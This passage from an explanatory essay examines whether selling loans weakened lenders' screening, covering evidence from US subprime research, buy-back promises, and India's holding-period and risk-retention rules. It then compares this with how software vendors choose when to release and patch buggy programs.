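Suppose a check costs 1% of the loan and identifies a quarter of future defaulters. The lender then checks every applicant whose chance of default is above 4%. Among applicants just over that limit, the check removes a quarter of the defaulters, so about 3% of those who get loans default. Applicants just under the limit get loans without a check, and about 4% of them default. Loans to the slightly safer applicants therefore default more often, even though the lender hasn't sold any loans.

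If investors' preferences caused the jump, the share of loans that lenders sold should rise at 620, which the other explanation does not predict. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues worked mainly with data on sold loans, from which that share cannot be calculated. Bubb and Kaufman used data that also covered loans kept by lenders, and found jumps in the number of loans and in the default rate at both 620 and 660, but no matching jump in the share sold.

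Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues replied that this analysis mixed two separate markets. They argued that only private buyers used the rule of thumb, so including loans bound for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac concealed its effect. Bubb and Kaufman answered that the markets overlapped, since at least 18% of the loans in their 2003–2007 sample of ordinary-sized mortgages had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. They also found the same jump in defaults, but no jump in sales, among "jumbo" mortgages, which are too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy. The jumbo evidence is less settled than the rest, because the 2009 version of their paper reported that a smaller share of jumbo loans was sold just below 620. Lenders kept using the cutoffs in 2008 and 2009, after private securitisation had stopped.

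Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues treated laws against predatory lending in Georgia and New Jersey as obstacles to selling loans, and reported that the default pattern at a credit score of 620 changed while the laws were in force. Bubb and Kaufman object that the laws also restricted risky lending directly, and they found no effect on the share of loans sold. They also criticise the focus on loans with little documentation. Lenders screen borrowers partly by asking for documents, so selecting loans by their level of documentation can bias a measurement of screening.

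The jump in defaults at a credit score of 620 is good evidence that lenders' checks affected defaults, but weak evidence that selling loans made those checks worse. Loans below 620 could still be sold, even if selling them was hard. Elul reports that 57% of the loans in one pool from New Century, a large subprime lender, had scores below 620. Even if loans did become sharply easier to sell at 620, that would not prove that selling them weakened the checks, because easier funding lets lenders accept riskier borrowers without becoming careless.

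### Comparing loans that lenders sold and kept

Purnanandam (2011), in *Originate-to-Distribute Model and the Subprime Mortgage Crisis*, tested the effect of selling loans with a method that did not rely on the 620 cutoff. He compared banks that had been selling most of their mortgages with banks that had sold few. When the market for these loans seized up in mid-2007, the heavy sellers were left holding loans that would otherwise have moved to investors before defaults appeared. They had made unusually poor loans, and differences in borrowers' recorded characteristics, location or the banks' cost of funds did not explain the gap. The gap was larger at banks with little capital of their own. Banks that chose to sell heavily may still have differed from other banks in ways the data did not record.

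Elul followed mortgages from 2005 and 2006 until April 2009, comparing privately securitised loans with similar loans that lenders had kept or sold elsewhere. Among prime borrowers (those with good credit), privately securitised adjustable-rate loans became delinquent at a 30% higher rate. Among subprime borrowers, however, privately securitised loans seemed to default less.

Elul traced the subprime result to loans that had defaulted before lenders could sell them. Among subprime adjustable-rate loans of ordinary size, nearly 34% of those still with the lender had fallen behind within six months of closing, compared with 20% of those in private securities. Lenders may have meant to sell many of these failed loans too, but the loans were counted as kept and made that group look worse. When Elul removed every loan with a missed payment in its first six months, the securitised loans no longer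 looked safer. Ordinary-sized adjustable-rate loans in private securities then looked riskier than the kept ones, but this difference disappeared when he compared loans from the same lender in a smaller sample.

Anyone making this comparison in 2005 or 2006 would have been misled. Prime fixed-rate loans in private securities were then less likely to default than similar loans elsewhere, and prime adjustable-rate loans were only slightly more likely to. The large gap appeared from 2007, as house prices fell. Elul's data do not show whether investors had received a better price for taking the extra risk. They also cannot distinguish careless screening from selection, in which a lender checks all its borrowers carefully and then sells the worst loans.

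### What a slow sale can reveal

If lenders know more about their loans than investors do, investors can learn about a loan's quality from how long the lender is willing to hold it. Suppose investors would pay $102,000 for a sound loan and $98,000 for a weak one, but only the lender knows which is which. Holding either loan costs the lender $400 a month, because it cannot lend that money again until it sells the loan. If the borrower defaults before the sale, the lender loses $40,000. The weak loan has a 2% chance of default each month, which adds an average of $800 to the monthly cost of holding it, while the sound loan has a 0.15% chance, which adds $60.

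A lender can signal that a loan is sound by waiting to sell it, because holding a weak loan costs more. A lender could gain $4,000 by passing off a weak loan as a sound one, but holding the weak loan costs $1,200 a month, which would cancel the gain after three and a third months. If investors pay the higher price only for loans held at least that long, the lender has reason to sell weak loans immediately. Holding a sound loan for the same time costs about $1,500, which leaves the lender about $2,500 better off than if it had sold at the lower price.

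The reward for waiting also gives lenders a reason to screen borrowers. In the example, a lender gains about $2,500, before the cost of screening, by screening well enough to make a sound loan instead of a weak one. If investors paid the same price for every loan, a lender that sold immediately would gain nothing from screening.

Adelino, Wei and Zhao show that this arrangement can break down. If investors believe that lenders do no checking, they pay the low price however long the lender has held the loan. Lenders then have no reason to check or to wait, so the belief proves correct. Careful and careless lending can each be self-sustaining when investors value the loans much more than lenders do. When the difference is smaller, a lender facing pessimistic investors would do better to screen carefully and keep its loans, so careless lending does not last. Adelino, Wei and Zhao fitted their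 model to data from before 2008 and concluded that both outcomes were possible in that market. They suggest that the market drifted towards careless lending during the boom. That fits the fall in loan quality, but the fall could have other causes.

Adelino, Gerardi and Hartman-Glaser (2019), in *Are lemons sold first?*, found a strong link between later sale and better performance in privately securitised mortgages. Pools of older loans also sold at lower yields, which means investors paid more for them. The effects were strongest for Alt-A loans, where lenders often had little paperwork to show buyers.

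Adelino, Wei and Zhao added a measure of screening, the number of days between a borrower's application and closing. Lenders use this time to value the property, collect documents and make other checks, although a borrower who is slow to move house can also lengthen it. They tested the measure on low-documentation loans to borrowers with credit scores near 620. Lenders processed Alt-A loans 2.4 days faster just above 620 than just below it, or 1.2 days faster when the comparison was between loans from the same lender. For subprime loans, the difference was half a day or less.

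Faster processing above a credit score of 620 supports the view that lenders checked those borrowers less. It doesn't show why, because both Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues and Bubb and Kaufman expect less checking there. Processing time is also a crude measure of effort. Across all Alt-A loans, an extra month of processing was associated with a default rate 0.18 percentage points lower, so the 2.4-day difference would account for only about 0.01 points of the 1.4-point jump in defaults.

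Overall, lenders took longer to process loans whose recorded characteristics looked riskier. But among loans with the same recorded characteristics, those that took longer defaulted less often. Compared with loans processed in under a week, the default rate was about 0.6 percentage points lower for loans that took four weeks and about 1 point lower for those that took eight weeks or more. This is the best evidence that lenders used the extra days for useful checks, because without them borrowers with complicated or doubtful applications would probably have defaulted more often.

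With processing time held constant, each additional month before sale was associated with a default rate 0.23 points lower for Alt-A loans and 0.38 points lower for subprime loans. Some of this pattern is automatic, because loans that default early are never securitized and loans sold later have already survived longer. Adelino, Wei and Zhao therefore repeated the analysis excluding loans that defaulted in their first nine months. The relationships weakened somewhat but remained.

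The link between slow processing and slow sale was much smaller. Within the same lender, loans that took an extra month to process sold only about four to six hours later, after controls for when the loan closed and when the issuer created the security. Those controls remove most of the variation in time to sale, and the relationship is steeper without them. A lender that used one fast channel to both approve and sell loans could also produce the pattern without meaning to signal anything. Adelino, Wei and Zhao reply that any such explanation must also account for why slowly processed loans looked riskier on paper but performed better than their paperwork predicted.

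Waiting can also help investors directly by giving them a few months of payments to examine. Elul cites research on a single lender whose securitised loans looked riskier at closing than the loans it kept, but later performed better. The researchers attributed this to investors choosing among the loans with information that became available after closing. But for subprime loans, waiting three more months before sale was associated with a default rate only about 1.1 percentage points lower, far less than the deterioration between 2002 and 2007.

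### Sending bad loans back

Changing the terms of a loan could sometimes prevent a foreclosure once the borrower was in trouble. Securitisation may have made such changes harder, because the servicer dealt with the borrower but the losses fell on many investors, who had difficulty agreeing on what to do. Keys, Piskorski and colleagues consider the evidence for this effect overwhelming, while Elul points to research that disputes it. Servicers also struggled to tell which borrowers needed help, and offering easier terms only to those who had stopped paying gave others a reason to stop.

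Investors could also try to return a loan to the lender. Sale contracts often required the lender to buy back a loan after an *early payment default*, a missed payment in the first few months. Lenders also gave warranties about each loan, for example that they had recorded the borrower's income correctly, and had to buy the loan back if a warranty proved false. A missed early payment was much easier to prove than a false statement about income, but the early payment default clause soon expired. In the first section's loan example, a three-month clause would cover only about 12 of every 100 loans that eventually default.

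A buy-back moved the loss to the lender that had approved the loan, which gave the lender a reason to check borrowers. The lender had to repay roughly the full price for a loan it could resell only at a discount.

Repurchase demands helped bring down New Century, one of the largest US subprime lenders. In 2006 more of its borrowers missed their first payments, and investors demanded that it buy back the loans. On 7 February 2007 the company announced that it had understated its losses on these loans and would have to correct its accounts for the first three quarters of 2006. In March its banks stopped providing short-term credit, and on 2 April it filed for bankruptcy.

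Michael Missal, the examiner in New Century's bankruptcy, reported in 2008 that the company had calculated its reserve for buy-backs from the loans it had sold in the previous 90 days, even though a backlog of older claims was building up. The reserve therefore left out claims that took longer to arrive. Investors were also paying less for new subprime loans, which reduced the income the company needed to meet the claims.

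A lender can fail because it promised to buy back loans, even if the promise looked affordable. Suppose a lender has $60 million of its own money and has sold 10,000 loans of $200,000 each. It resells each loan it buys back for $150,000, losing $50,000.

| Share of loans returned | Cash needed to buy them back | Final loss after resale | Share of the loss the lender can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $40 million | $10 million | 100% |
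| 5% | $100 million | $25 million | 100% |
| 12% | $240 million | $60 million | 100% |
| 20% | $400 million | $100 million | 60% |
| 30% | $600 million | $150 million | 40% |

At 5%, the lender can more than cover the final loss but is $40 million short of the cash it needs to buy back the loans. It has to borrow the difference until it can resell them, and a bank that has just learned of the claims may refuse to lend. At 20%, the lender cannot cover the loss even if it can borrow, so investors have to join its other creditors in bankruptcy.

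Bad loans also tend to be returned around the same time, because a fall in house prices affects borrowers from many lenders. Returned loans then sell for less, and several lenders may be unable to pay at once. An investor who judged the promise by how reliably lenders had honoured it during the boom would have overestimated its value. The promise also stops discouraging careless lending once claims exceed what the lender can pay. In the example, the investors, not the lender, lose $50,000 on each bad loan beyond the first 12%.

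## Rules that make lenders wait or keep a share of the risk

A lender's promise to buy back bad loans is worth little once the lender has run out of money, so regulators have looked for ways to make lenders bear losses without relying on such a promise. India requires a lender to hold a loan for some months before selling it. India, the United States and the European Union require companies that turn loans into securities to keep part of the risk. Economists have also studied contracts under which investors pay the lender only after seeing how the loans perform.

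### India's minimum holding period

After the 2008 crisis, the Reserve Bank of India proposed that lenders hold loans for a period before securitising them. Its *Second Quarter Review of Monetary Policy for the Year 2009-10* (2010) cited reports that some lenders were making loans solely to securitise them immediately. Some had sold loans for construction projects before paying them out in full, which left investors with the risk that the project would never be finished.

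The Reserve Bank of India's final guidelines, *Revisions to the Guidelines on Securitisation Transactions* (2012), gave two reasons for making lenders wait before selling loans. Lenders should not pass on the risk of unfinished projects, and borrowers should show some record of repayment before the sale, "to ensure better underwriting standards". The guidelines measured the wait in instalments, but by September 2021 the central bank was measuring it in months, according to the legal news site SCC Online (2021).

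| Length of loan | 2010 proposal | 2012 rule, for monthly repayments | Rule since 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 years | 9 months | 3 instalments | 3 months |
| 2 to 5 years | 12 months | 6 instalments | 6 months |
| Over 5 years | 12 months | 12 instalments | 6 months |

The Reserve Bank of India's *Transfer and Distribution of Credit Risk* directions (2025), updated on 1 July 2026, contain the current rule for non-banking financial companies. The Reserve Bank's *Commercial Banks* directions (2025) set the same waiting periods for banks. For a secured loan, the period starts when the lender registers its claim on the collateral. For an unsecured loan, it starts with the first repayment, so it doesn't start if the borrower never pays.

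In the first section's loan example, where defaults take 24 months on average, a lender that waits six months sees about 22% of the eventual defaults. With the 12-month wait proposed in 2010, it would have seen 39%. A three-month wait reveals only 12% of the defaults on a long loan, but a larger share on a short one, because less time remains for later defaults. If borrowers default at the same monthly rate until the loan ends, three months reveal about 19% of the defaults on a two-year loan and 30% on a one-year loan.

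The rule works better against loans to borrowers who never intended to pay, or never could. The rating agency Fitch said a holding period would eliminate the risk of default on the first payment, according to the investment news site Hedgeweek. This is true if a payment falls due during the holding period. The 2012 rule guaranteed that by measuring the wait in instalments. Under the current rule, a lender could in principle grant a six-month payment holiday on a secured loan and sell the loan before the first payment was due.

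Having to wait gives the lender a reason to screen borrowers, because it cannot sell a loan in default through the ordinary route. It can sell a troubled loan under separate rules, but a buyer who knows about the trouble will pay less. In ordinary loan sales, the Reserve Bank of India forbids the seller to guarantee the loans or take them back, unless the seller broke a warranty about facts it could check at the time of sale. A warranty cannot cover the borrower's future ability to pay. If a carelessly made loan survives the six-month wait and defaults after the sale, the buyer therefore bears the loss.

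The buyer must check that the seller observed the holding period. If the sale breaks the rules, the seller must keep the whole loan on its books, and the buyer must hold capital equal to the full amount it acquired. The buyer's own staff must also examine the loans as carefully as if they were making the loans themselves. If they can examine only part of a portfolio, they must examine at least a third of it, and the seller must keep 10% of the risk.

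Several kinds of sale are exempt from the wait:

- loans that an arranging lender shares out among a syndicate of lenders
- the sale of a whole portfolio by a lender leaving that line of business
- troubled loans, which have their own rules
- certain business invoices due within 90 days, if the buyer checks the customer who owes the money

Banks have further exemptions, including for loans that move to another lender at the borrower's request. A lender that bought a loan must hold it for six months before reselling it. For a project loan, the holding period starts only when the project begins commercial operation.

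Some farm loans fall due in a single payment, so a holding period before that date would produce no repayment data. The Reserve Bank of India's *Securitisation Transactions* directions for non-banking financial companies (2025) exempt such loans from the holding period if they last no more than two years and the borrower repaid earlier loans within 90 days of the due date. The exemption relies on the borrower's repayment history instead of data on the new loan, which is reasonable as long as the new loan resembles the old ones.

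### Keeping part of the risk

The United States and the European Union require firms to keep a share of the risk but have no general holding period. A US rule adopted in 2014 requires the company that organises a securitisation to keep at least 5% of the credit risk. The company can keep an equal share of every class of security, a first-loss piece that absorbs losses before other investors do, or a mixture. Securities backed entirely by "qualified mortgages" are exempt. These mortgages cannot have certain risky terms, and the lender must check the borrower's income. In 2018 a US appeals court also exempted managers who buy corporate loans on the open market and package them.

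For most loans other than home mortgages, the US duty lasts at least two years and until the outstanding balance has fallen to a third of the original. For home mortgages it lasts between five and seven years. In the loan example, about 63% of defaults have appeared after two years and 92% after five, so even the shortest US period covers far more of the defaults than India's wait does.

In the European Union, the duty to keep 5% lasts as long as the securitisation. A company can meet it by keeping a random sample of the loans it would otherwise have sold. Because the sample is random, the company can't keep its best loans and sell the rest, a practice that is one possible explanation for the poor performance of the securitised US mortgages described in the previous section.

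India requires lenders to hold loans for a minimum period before securitising them, and to keep a share of the pool afterwards. Its securitisation directions set that share at 5% for loans of up to two years, 10% for longer loans, and 5% for home mortgages of any length. If the deal has a first-loss position, the lender must take the first 5% in that form. The lender cannot sell or hedge its share, or move it to another company in its group.

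A lender's incentives depend on the form of its stake as well as the percentage it keeps. Suppose a lender makes 1,000 loans of $10,000 each and loses $5,000 on every default. The table shows how much of the loss the lender would bear if each rule applied alone, ignoring interest and the sale price.

| Share of loans that default | Total loss | Six-month wait | Equal 5% share of everything | 5% first-loss piece |
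|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $250,000 | $55,000 | $12,500 | $250,000 |
| 10% | $500,000 | $111,000 | $25,000 | $500,000 |
| 20% | $1,000,000 | $221,000 | $50,000 | $500,000 |

If careless screening raises the default rate from 5% to 10%, the lender loses an extra $12,500 with an equal share and $250,000 with a first-loss piece. But if the rate rises from 10% to 20%, a lender with a first-loss piece loses nothing more, because the piece is already gone. The first-loss piece therefore gives a lender that expects heavy losses whatever it does no reason to prevent further ones. The other two rules create a weaker incentive, but some of it remains at any default rate.

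Waiting also ties up much more money than keeping a share. If the lender's funds cost three percentage points a year more than investors' funds, holding all $10 million for six months costs $150,000, while holding 5% of it costs $15,000 a year. Waiting is expensive for what it achieves because the lender has to finance all 1,000 loans to bear the losses on the 11 to 44 that default early.

The effect of retention rules on lending is hard to measure, partly because some lenders already kept a stake. Hedgeweek reported that, according to Fitch, Indian lenders had provided the first-loss protection in most securitisations before the central bank required it. A comparison of Indian loans made before and after the rule could therefore find little difference even if keeping a stake makes lenders screen borrowers better.

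### Paying the lender later

In *Optimal securitization with moral hazard*, Hartman-Glaser, Piskorski and Tchistyi (2012) looked for the cheapest contract that would make a lender screen borrowers when investors cannot observe the screening. They concluded that the main incentive should come from when investors pay the lender, and that the wait for payment can be short even if the mortgages last for decades.

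In their model, a lender decides at the start whether to spend an amount $C$ on screening a pool of $N$ loans. Each loan defaults at a constant yearly rate, $\lambda_L$ if the lender screens and $\lambda_H$ if it does not. The lender values early payment more than the investors do, because it could use the cash to make new loans.

Under the best contract, the investors take over all the loans immediately but pay nothing until a set date. If no loan has defaulted by then, they pay a single lump sum. If even one has defaulted, they keep the loans and never pay. A 2009 draft by Hartman-Glaser and colleagues gives the length of the wait as

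$$t_0 = \frac{1}{N(\lambda_H - \lambda_L)} \ln\left(\frac{a_0 + C}{a_0}\right),$$

where $a_0$ is the present value of what the lender expects to earn after paying for screening. The wait is longer when screening is expensive, and shorter when careless lending produces many more defaults.

Suppose a pool has 100 loans, which default at a rate of 0.5% a year if the lender screens them and 1% if it does not. Screening costs $80,000, and the lender must expect a payment worth $200,000 today, leaving $120,000 after costs. The formula gives a wait of just over a year. A screened pool has about a 60% chance of reaching that date without a default, and an unscreened pool about 36%. If the lender discounts future income at 8% a year, the lump sum has to be about $362,000 to make up for the delay and the risk of getting nothing. Skipping the screening saves the lender $80,000 but lowers the expected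 present value of its payment by the same amount, so the lender gains nothing by skipping it.

A deferred payment can give lenders a reason to be careful even when it depends on data that are far from mature. The first section showed that a few early defaults are a poor guide to a loan pool's quality. In the example, 40% of careful lenders receive nothing and 36% of careless lenders receive the full payment. The payment would therefore be a very poor way to identify careful lenders, but it still makes carefulness worth its cost.

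A larger pool shortens the wait because it produces more defaults to learn from. With the same fee and screening cost, a pool of 50 loans would double the wait to about two years. Hartman-Glaser and colleagues call this an information effect, and it does not depend on spreading risk across many borrowers.

In the model, retention costs more than a single delayed payment because a retained share pays out over the whole life of the loans. Much of that income arrives long after investors have learned enough about the loans, when it is worth less to an impatient lender. Income in the first weeks gives the lender little incentive to screen, because few loans have had time to default whether or not the lender screened them. Moving the early payments later and the late payments earlier results in one payment on a single date. If investors discount at 5% in the example, the delay raises the cost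 of a $200,000 payment by about $6,000. The 2009 draft reports substantial savings compared with making the lender keep a fraction of the pool or a first-loss piece, and it estimates a wait of about one year under reasonable assumptions.

Investors could still pay the lender on the first day if the lender put the proceeds into safe bonds and pledged them against defaults. If a loan defaulted during the waiting period, the investors would take the bonds. This would protect investors better than New Century's promise to buy back loans because the money would already be set aside.

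The model's assumptions favour a short wait. In the model, bad loans default at a higher rate from the first day, whereas US subprime loans with low introductory rates and rising house prices could look sound for two or three years. A one-year contract signed in 2004 might have paid many careless lenders in full. The model also treats defaults as independent once the lender has chosen whether to screen. In a recession, careful and careless lenders would both lose their payment, and that prospect would weaken the incentive to screen. The model's lender is also indifferent to risk, while a small company could hardly bear a 40% chance of earning nothing.

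India has used a milder kind of deferral. A 2006 accounting rule made banks spread their reported profit from a securitisation over the life of the securities, partly to discourage originate-to-distribute lending, though they still received the cash at the time of sale. The Reserve Bank of India relaxed the rule in 2012 on the grounds that the holding period and retention requirements would now partly serve the same purpose. Under the current directions for direct loan sales, lenders record realised profits in the period of the sale but cannot count profits not yet received in cash towards their capital until the loans mature.

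### What delay does to loan officers

A rule that makes the company careful may not affect the employee who approves the loan. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015) tested how different pay schemes change the decisions of commercial bank loan officers. They had experienced officers in India assess real loan applications in a controlled setting, and they assigned the pay schemes so that careful officers could not choose the ones that suited them. The officers made 14,675 decisions covering about $88 million of credit.

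| Pay scheme | What earned money | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Volume pay | Approving a loan | More loans of lower quality; profit per loan lower by up to 5% of the median loan |
| Weak performance pay | Approving a loan that performed | The baseline for comparison |
| Strong performance pay | Approving a loan that performed, with a penalty for default | More effort and more bad loans detected; profit per loan higher by up to 3.5% of the median loan |

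Strong performance pay reduced the number of loans only slightly, so most of the gain came from officers choosing better loans. Officers paid by volume still rejected some applications. Cole and colleagues attribute this to the officers' concern for their careers and reputations, which the researchers think would be stronger in a real bank than in the experiment.

Officers paid by volume also gave loans safer internal risk ratings, by up to 0.3 standard deviations, regardless of the loans' quality. A portfolio approved under such a scheme could therefore be worse than another but look safer on the bank's own ratings. An investor who used those ratings to compare two lenders could choose the one that paid its staff for volume.

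When Cole and colleagues delayed the payment by three months, officers under strong performance pay put 5 to 14% less effort into screening, and loan quality fell by a smaller amount. The delay also reduced the harm from volume pay. Both effects make sense if people care less about money they will receive later, however they earn it.

This result is compatible with Hartman-Glaser and colleagues' model because the two delays do different things. In the experiment, officers could receive performance pay without the delay, so waiting three months made the reward less attractive without making it a better measure of their work. A real bank cannot know on the day it approves a loan whether the borrower will repay, so it has to choose between paying officers early on poor information and paying them later on better information. The experiment measures how much paying later weakens the incentive,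 and that effect is modest compared with the damage from paying for volume. In the model, investors compensate for the delay by paying more, which a bank could also do.

Cole and colleagues also tried making officers bear more of the loss from a bad decision, which they compare to giving an officer a share in the loan. Officers screened more carefully and lent more cautiously, but profits improved only moderately. This is indirect evidence for retention, because retention rules cover companies rather than individual employees. The experiment also left out finding customers and monitoring them after the loan, which are separate jobs in the kind of lending it copied. An officer who did those jobs as well as screening might respond to strong performance pay by neglecting the tasks it does not reward.

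### Loans sold within days

Some consumer lenders now sell their loans within days of making them. An investor, often a private credit fund, agrees in advance to buy all the loans that meet certain criteria, up to a limit and for a fixed period. This gives the lender a predictable source of cash and the investor a steady supply of loans, but the investor commits to buying each loan before the borrower has made a payment.

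The US and EU retention rules apply to securitisations, so they generally do not require a lender that sells whole loans to a fund to keep any of them. If the fund later turns the loans into securities, someone has to keep 5%, usually the fund. The original lender's incentive then depends on the contract and on its hope of selling to the same investor again.

India permits a similar arrangement, called co-lending, and regulates it directly. Under Reserve Bank of India directions in force since 1 January 2026, two lenders agree in advance to share a stream of loans in fixed proportions. One makes the loans, and the other commits irrevocably to take its share of each within 15 days of the money going out. If they miss the deadline, the first lender has to keep the loan for the ordinary holding period of several months before selling it to anyone. The same holding period applies if the buyer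 did not commit beforehand.

Instead of waiting, a finance company in such an arrangement must keep at least 10% of every loan. The company that makes the loans may also guarantee its partner's losses up to 5% of the loans outstanding. In the earlier example of 1,000 loans, the 10% share alone would cost the lender $50,000 if 10% of borrowers defaulted, less than half of what it would lose under a six-month wait. If it also gave the full guarantee, calculated on the original $10 million, it would bear the entire $500,000 loss. The guarantee is optional, so the strength of the lender's incentive depends on what its partner negotiates.

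When one partner classes a borrower as being in trouble, the other must do the same, and they must exchange the information by the end of the next working day. This shortens the time between a missed payment and the other partner learning of it, but not the months before the borrower misses a payment.

An investor with a standing agreement can learn from the loans it has already bought, but it buys new loans faster than the old ones mature. Suppose it buys 1,000 loans a month for a year, with the same average of 24 months to default. At the end of the year it owns 12,000 loans, and only about 21% of their eventual defaults have appeared. If the lender relaxed its checks halfway through the year, the investor would have bought 6,000 of the weaker loans by the end of the year and seen about 12% of their eventual defaults.

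## Packaged software sold with bugs and patched later

A software company can repair a program that its customers already use by sending them a *patch*, a piece of replacement code, whereas a lender cannot improve a loan after selling it. Companies that sell packaged software, which customers install on their own computers, rely heavily on patches. *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting* (August and Niculescu, 2013) cites figures ranging from 7.5 defects per thousand lines of code in the least disciplined software organisations to 1.05 in the most disciplined. Even at the lower rate, a program of 40 million lines, the size of Windows XP, would contain about 42,000 defects. No vendor can find them all before release, so each has to decide when to stop looking.

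### When to stop testing

Okumoto and Goel worked out in 1980 which release date costs the vendor least. Nagaraju and Fiondella, in *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, restate the result. The program starts with $a$ faults on average, and testing finds each remaining fault at a constant rate $b$. After $t$ weeks, testers have found

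$$m(t) = a(1 - e^{-bt})$$

faults, and $a e^{-bt}$ remain. Repairing a fault costs $c_1$ before release and a larger amount, $c_2$, afterwards. Testing costs $c_3$ a week. If customers eventually run into every fault the testers missed, a release in week $T$ costs

$$c_1 a(1 - e^{-bT}) + c_2 a e^{-bT} + c_3 T.$$

One more week of testing finds about $a b e^{-bT}$ faults and saves $c_2 - c_1$ on each. Testing should stop when that saving has fallen to the cost of the week:

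$$(c_2 - c_1)\,a b\, e^{-bT} = c_3, \quad \text{or} \quad e^{-bT} = \frac{c_3}{(c_2 - c_1)\,ab}.$$

If the product's life is too short for customers to encounter every fault, the total cost is lower but the best release date stays the same. The table applies the formula to a program with 1,000 faults, a detection rate of 0.05 a week and a repair cost of 1 before release.

| Repair cost after release | Weekly cost of testing | Release week | Faults left |
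|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 46 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 18 | 400 |
| 1.4 | 20 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 50 | 28 | 250 |

In the third row, the vendor should not test at all, because late repairs cost barely more than early ones. In the last row, each week of delay also costs the vendor 30 in lost sales. According to *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009), Goel and Okumoto's testing cost can include this kind of penalty for late delivery.

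The number of faults left at the best release date is $c_3/((c_2 - c_1)b)$, which does not depend on how many the program started with. A program with 2,000 faults would need testing until week 60 instead of week 46, but it would still go on sale with 100 faults.

The first two rows could describe the same program. Suppose a fault that reaches customers costs 5 in total, 2 to the vendor and 3 to its customers. The vendor releases in week 18, which saves it about 255 compared with releasing in week 46 but costs its customers an extra 900.

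*A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) lists the assumptions behind the formula, including that every fault is equally easy to find and that repairs are instantaneous and perfect. A vendor also has to estimate $a$ and $b$ from the bugs found so far. Early in testing, it is hard to tell a few faults that surface quickly from many that surface slowly. Investors have the same difficulty with a young pool of loans.

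Nagaraju and Fiondella measured what this uncertainty can cost by replaying the record of a project in which testers found 397 faults. They set the cost of a repair at $100 before release and $15,000 after it, and re-estimated the best release date after each batch of data. A vendor that released as soon as the formula indicated it should would have stopped testing less than 40% of the way to the date that turned out best, and would have paid 21% more than if it had released on that date. Waiting for 20 more updates to the estimate would have cut the excess to about 5%. These figures come from a single project. They also count only the faults that testers had found by the end, so the true cost of stopping early was probably higher.

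Real use can also be harsher than testing. In *Discrete Optimal Testing/Maintenance Policy in a Software Development Project*, Rinsaka and Dohi found that harsher use justified less testing in a model where the vendor keeps a repair team for a limited time after release. Using one version of the model, fitted to 41 weeks of test data, they calculated a best testing period of 115 weeks if use was as demanding as testing and 93 weeks if it was three times as demanding. Harsher use exposes faults sooner, while the team is still there to repair them cheaply. In their example, a fault that appears after the team has gone costs five times as much.

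### One patch for every customer

Okumoto and Goel's formula does not include the number of customers. Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2006) argue in *Sell First, Fix Later* that this number matters a great deal for software, because preparing a patch costs about the same for a thousand customers as for a million.

Suppose testers find a bug just before the planned release. The vendor can delay for four weeks to fix it, or release now and patch it later. Patching later costs the vendor $100,000 more than fixing the bug before release. Each customer gains $1 from a week's use of the program, and the bug costs each customer $1.50 before the patch arrives.

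| Customers | Cost of delaying | Cost of releasing now and patching |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $40,000 | $115,000 |
| 40,000 | $160,000 | $160,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $4,000,000 | $1,600,000 |

Early release is better with more than 40,000 customers. If the product were a kettle that cost $10 to repair, early release would cost $11.50 per customer against $4 for delay, however many kettles the maker sold. Arora and colleagues likewise find that market size does not affect the quality of physical goods in their model.

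They also find that a software monopolist releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. Market size explains this if the monopolist sells to too few people, since a smaller market favors delay. Suppose 60,000 people would benefit from the program. Another copy costs almost nothing to make, so society does best if all of them get it, and early release is better for a market that large. A monopolist may earn more by charging a high price and selling to only 30,000. With that many customers, delaying costs $120,000 and releasing early costs $145,000, so the monopolist delays.

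The argument assumes that the monopolist charges every customer the same price. If it could charge each a different price, it would sell to all 60,000 and have no reason to delay. The argument also assumes that customers know roughly how buggy the program is, pay less for a buggier one, and install the patch. If they can't judge the bugs before buying, the vendor has no reason to count their $1.50 and may release at once without planning any patch. The finding is therefore a poor guide to whether actual vendors release too late, especially where customers learn about quality only after paying.

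In the model in Arora, Caulkins and Telang's 2003 draft, when two companies compete, the one offering customers more value releases its program sooner than a monopolist would. The program has more bugs at first, but the company invests more in patches.

### When the vendor runs the software

Many vendors now run programs on their own computers and give customers access over the internet. In Choudhary and Zhang's model (*Patching the Cloud*, 2015), such a vendor releases earlier and with more defects than a vendor of packaged software. It also patches a smaller proportion of the defects and makes more profit. Under Okumoto and Goel's formula, the vendor would instead have a reason to test for longer, because a vendor that runs the software itself bears more of the cost of defects.

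A likely explanation is that customers pay more for a program when they expect to lose less from its defects, which makes each week of sales more valuable to the vendor. Okumoto and Goel's formula leaves out revenue, so it cannot capture this effect. The result also limits what one can conclude from who pays for a defect, because if customers foresee the losses and the price falls to match, the vendor already bears them indirectly. Shifting losses to the vendor makes the most difference when customers don't foresee them, or when they fall on someone who never bought the program.

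### Customers who report bugs

Customers do some of the vendor's testing after release, a form of the learning by use discussed earlier. Many programs now automatically report crashes to the vendor. August and Niculescu note that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was receiving 2.5 million crash reports a day by 2010. Testers often cannot reproduce these failures, which result from the particular combination of software on a customer's computer.

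In their model, the vendor's testers find each remaining bug at a fixed rate until release. After that, the rate is

$$\rho \times N(t) \times \lambda_u,$$

where $N(t)$ is the number of customers, $\rho$ is the share who send reports, and $\lambda_u$ is what each of them contributes. Suppose testers find remaining bugs at a rate of 5% a week and each reporting customer adds one part in a million. If half of customers send reports, 100,000 customers match the testers and a million find bugs ten times as fast. A vendor with 1,000 customers would find bugs a hundred times more slowly than before release, since the model assumes that its own testing stops.

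August and Niculescu show that more bug reporting by customers can be a reason to release software later, though it usually seems a reason to release sooner. Staff have to read each report, work out what went wrong and check whether someone has already reported it, and in one study recognising a duplicate could take over 20 minutes. The vendor does better to find more bugs itself before release when reports are expensive to handle, bugs do little damage to its reputation, and customers find bugs slowly compared with the testers. More reporting brings the release forward when bugs harm the vendor's reputation badly and reports are cheap to handle. In the examples they plot, however, going from no reporting to full reporting moves the release date by no more than about 3% of the product's life.

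These results apply when bugs do not deter too many buyers and the vendor fixes reported bugs reasonably fast. If fixes are slow, finding more bugs after release helps less, and the vendor has a reason to delay the release.

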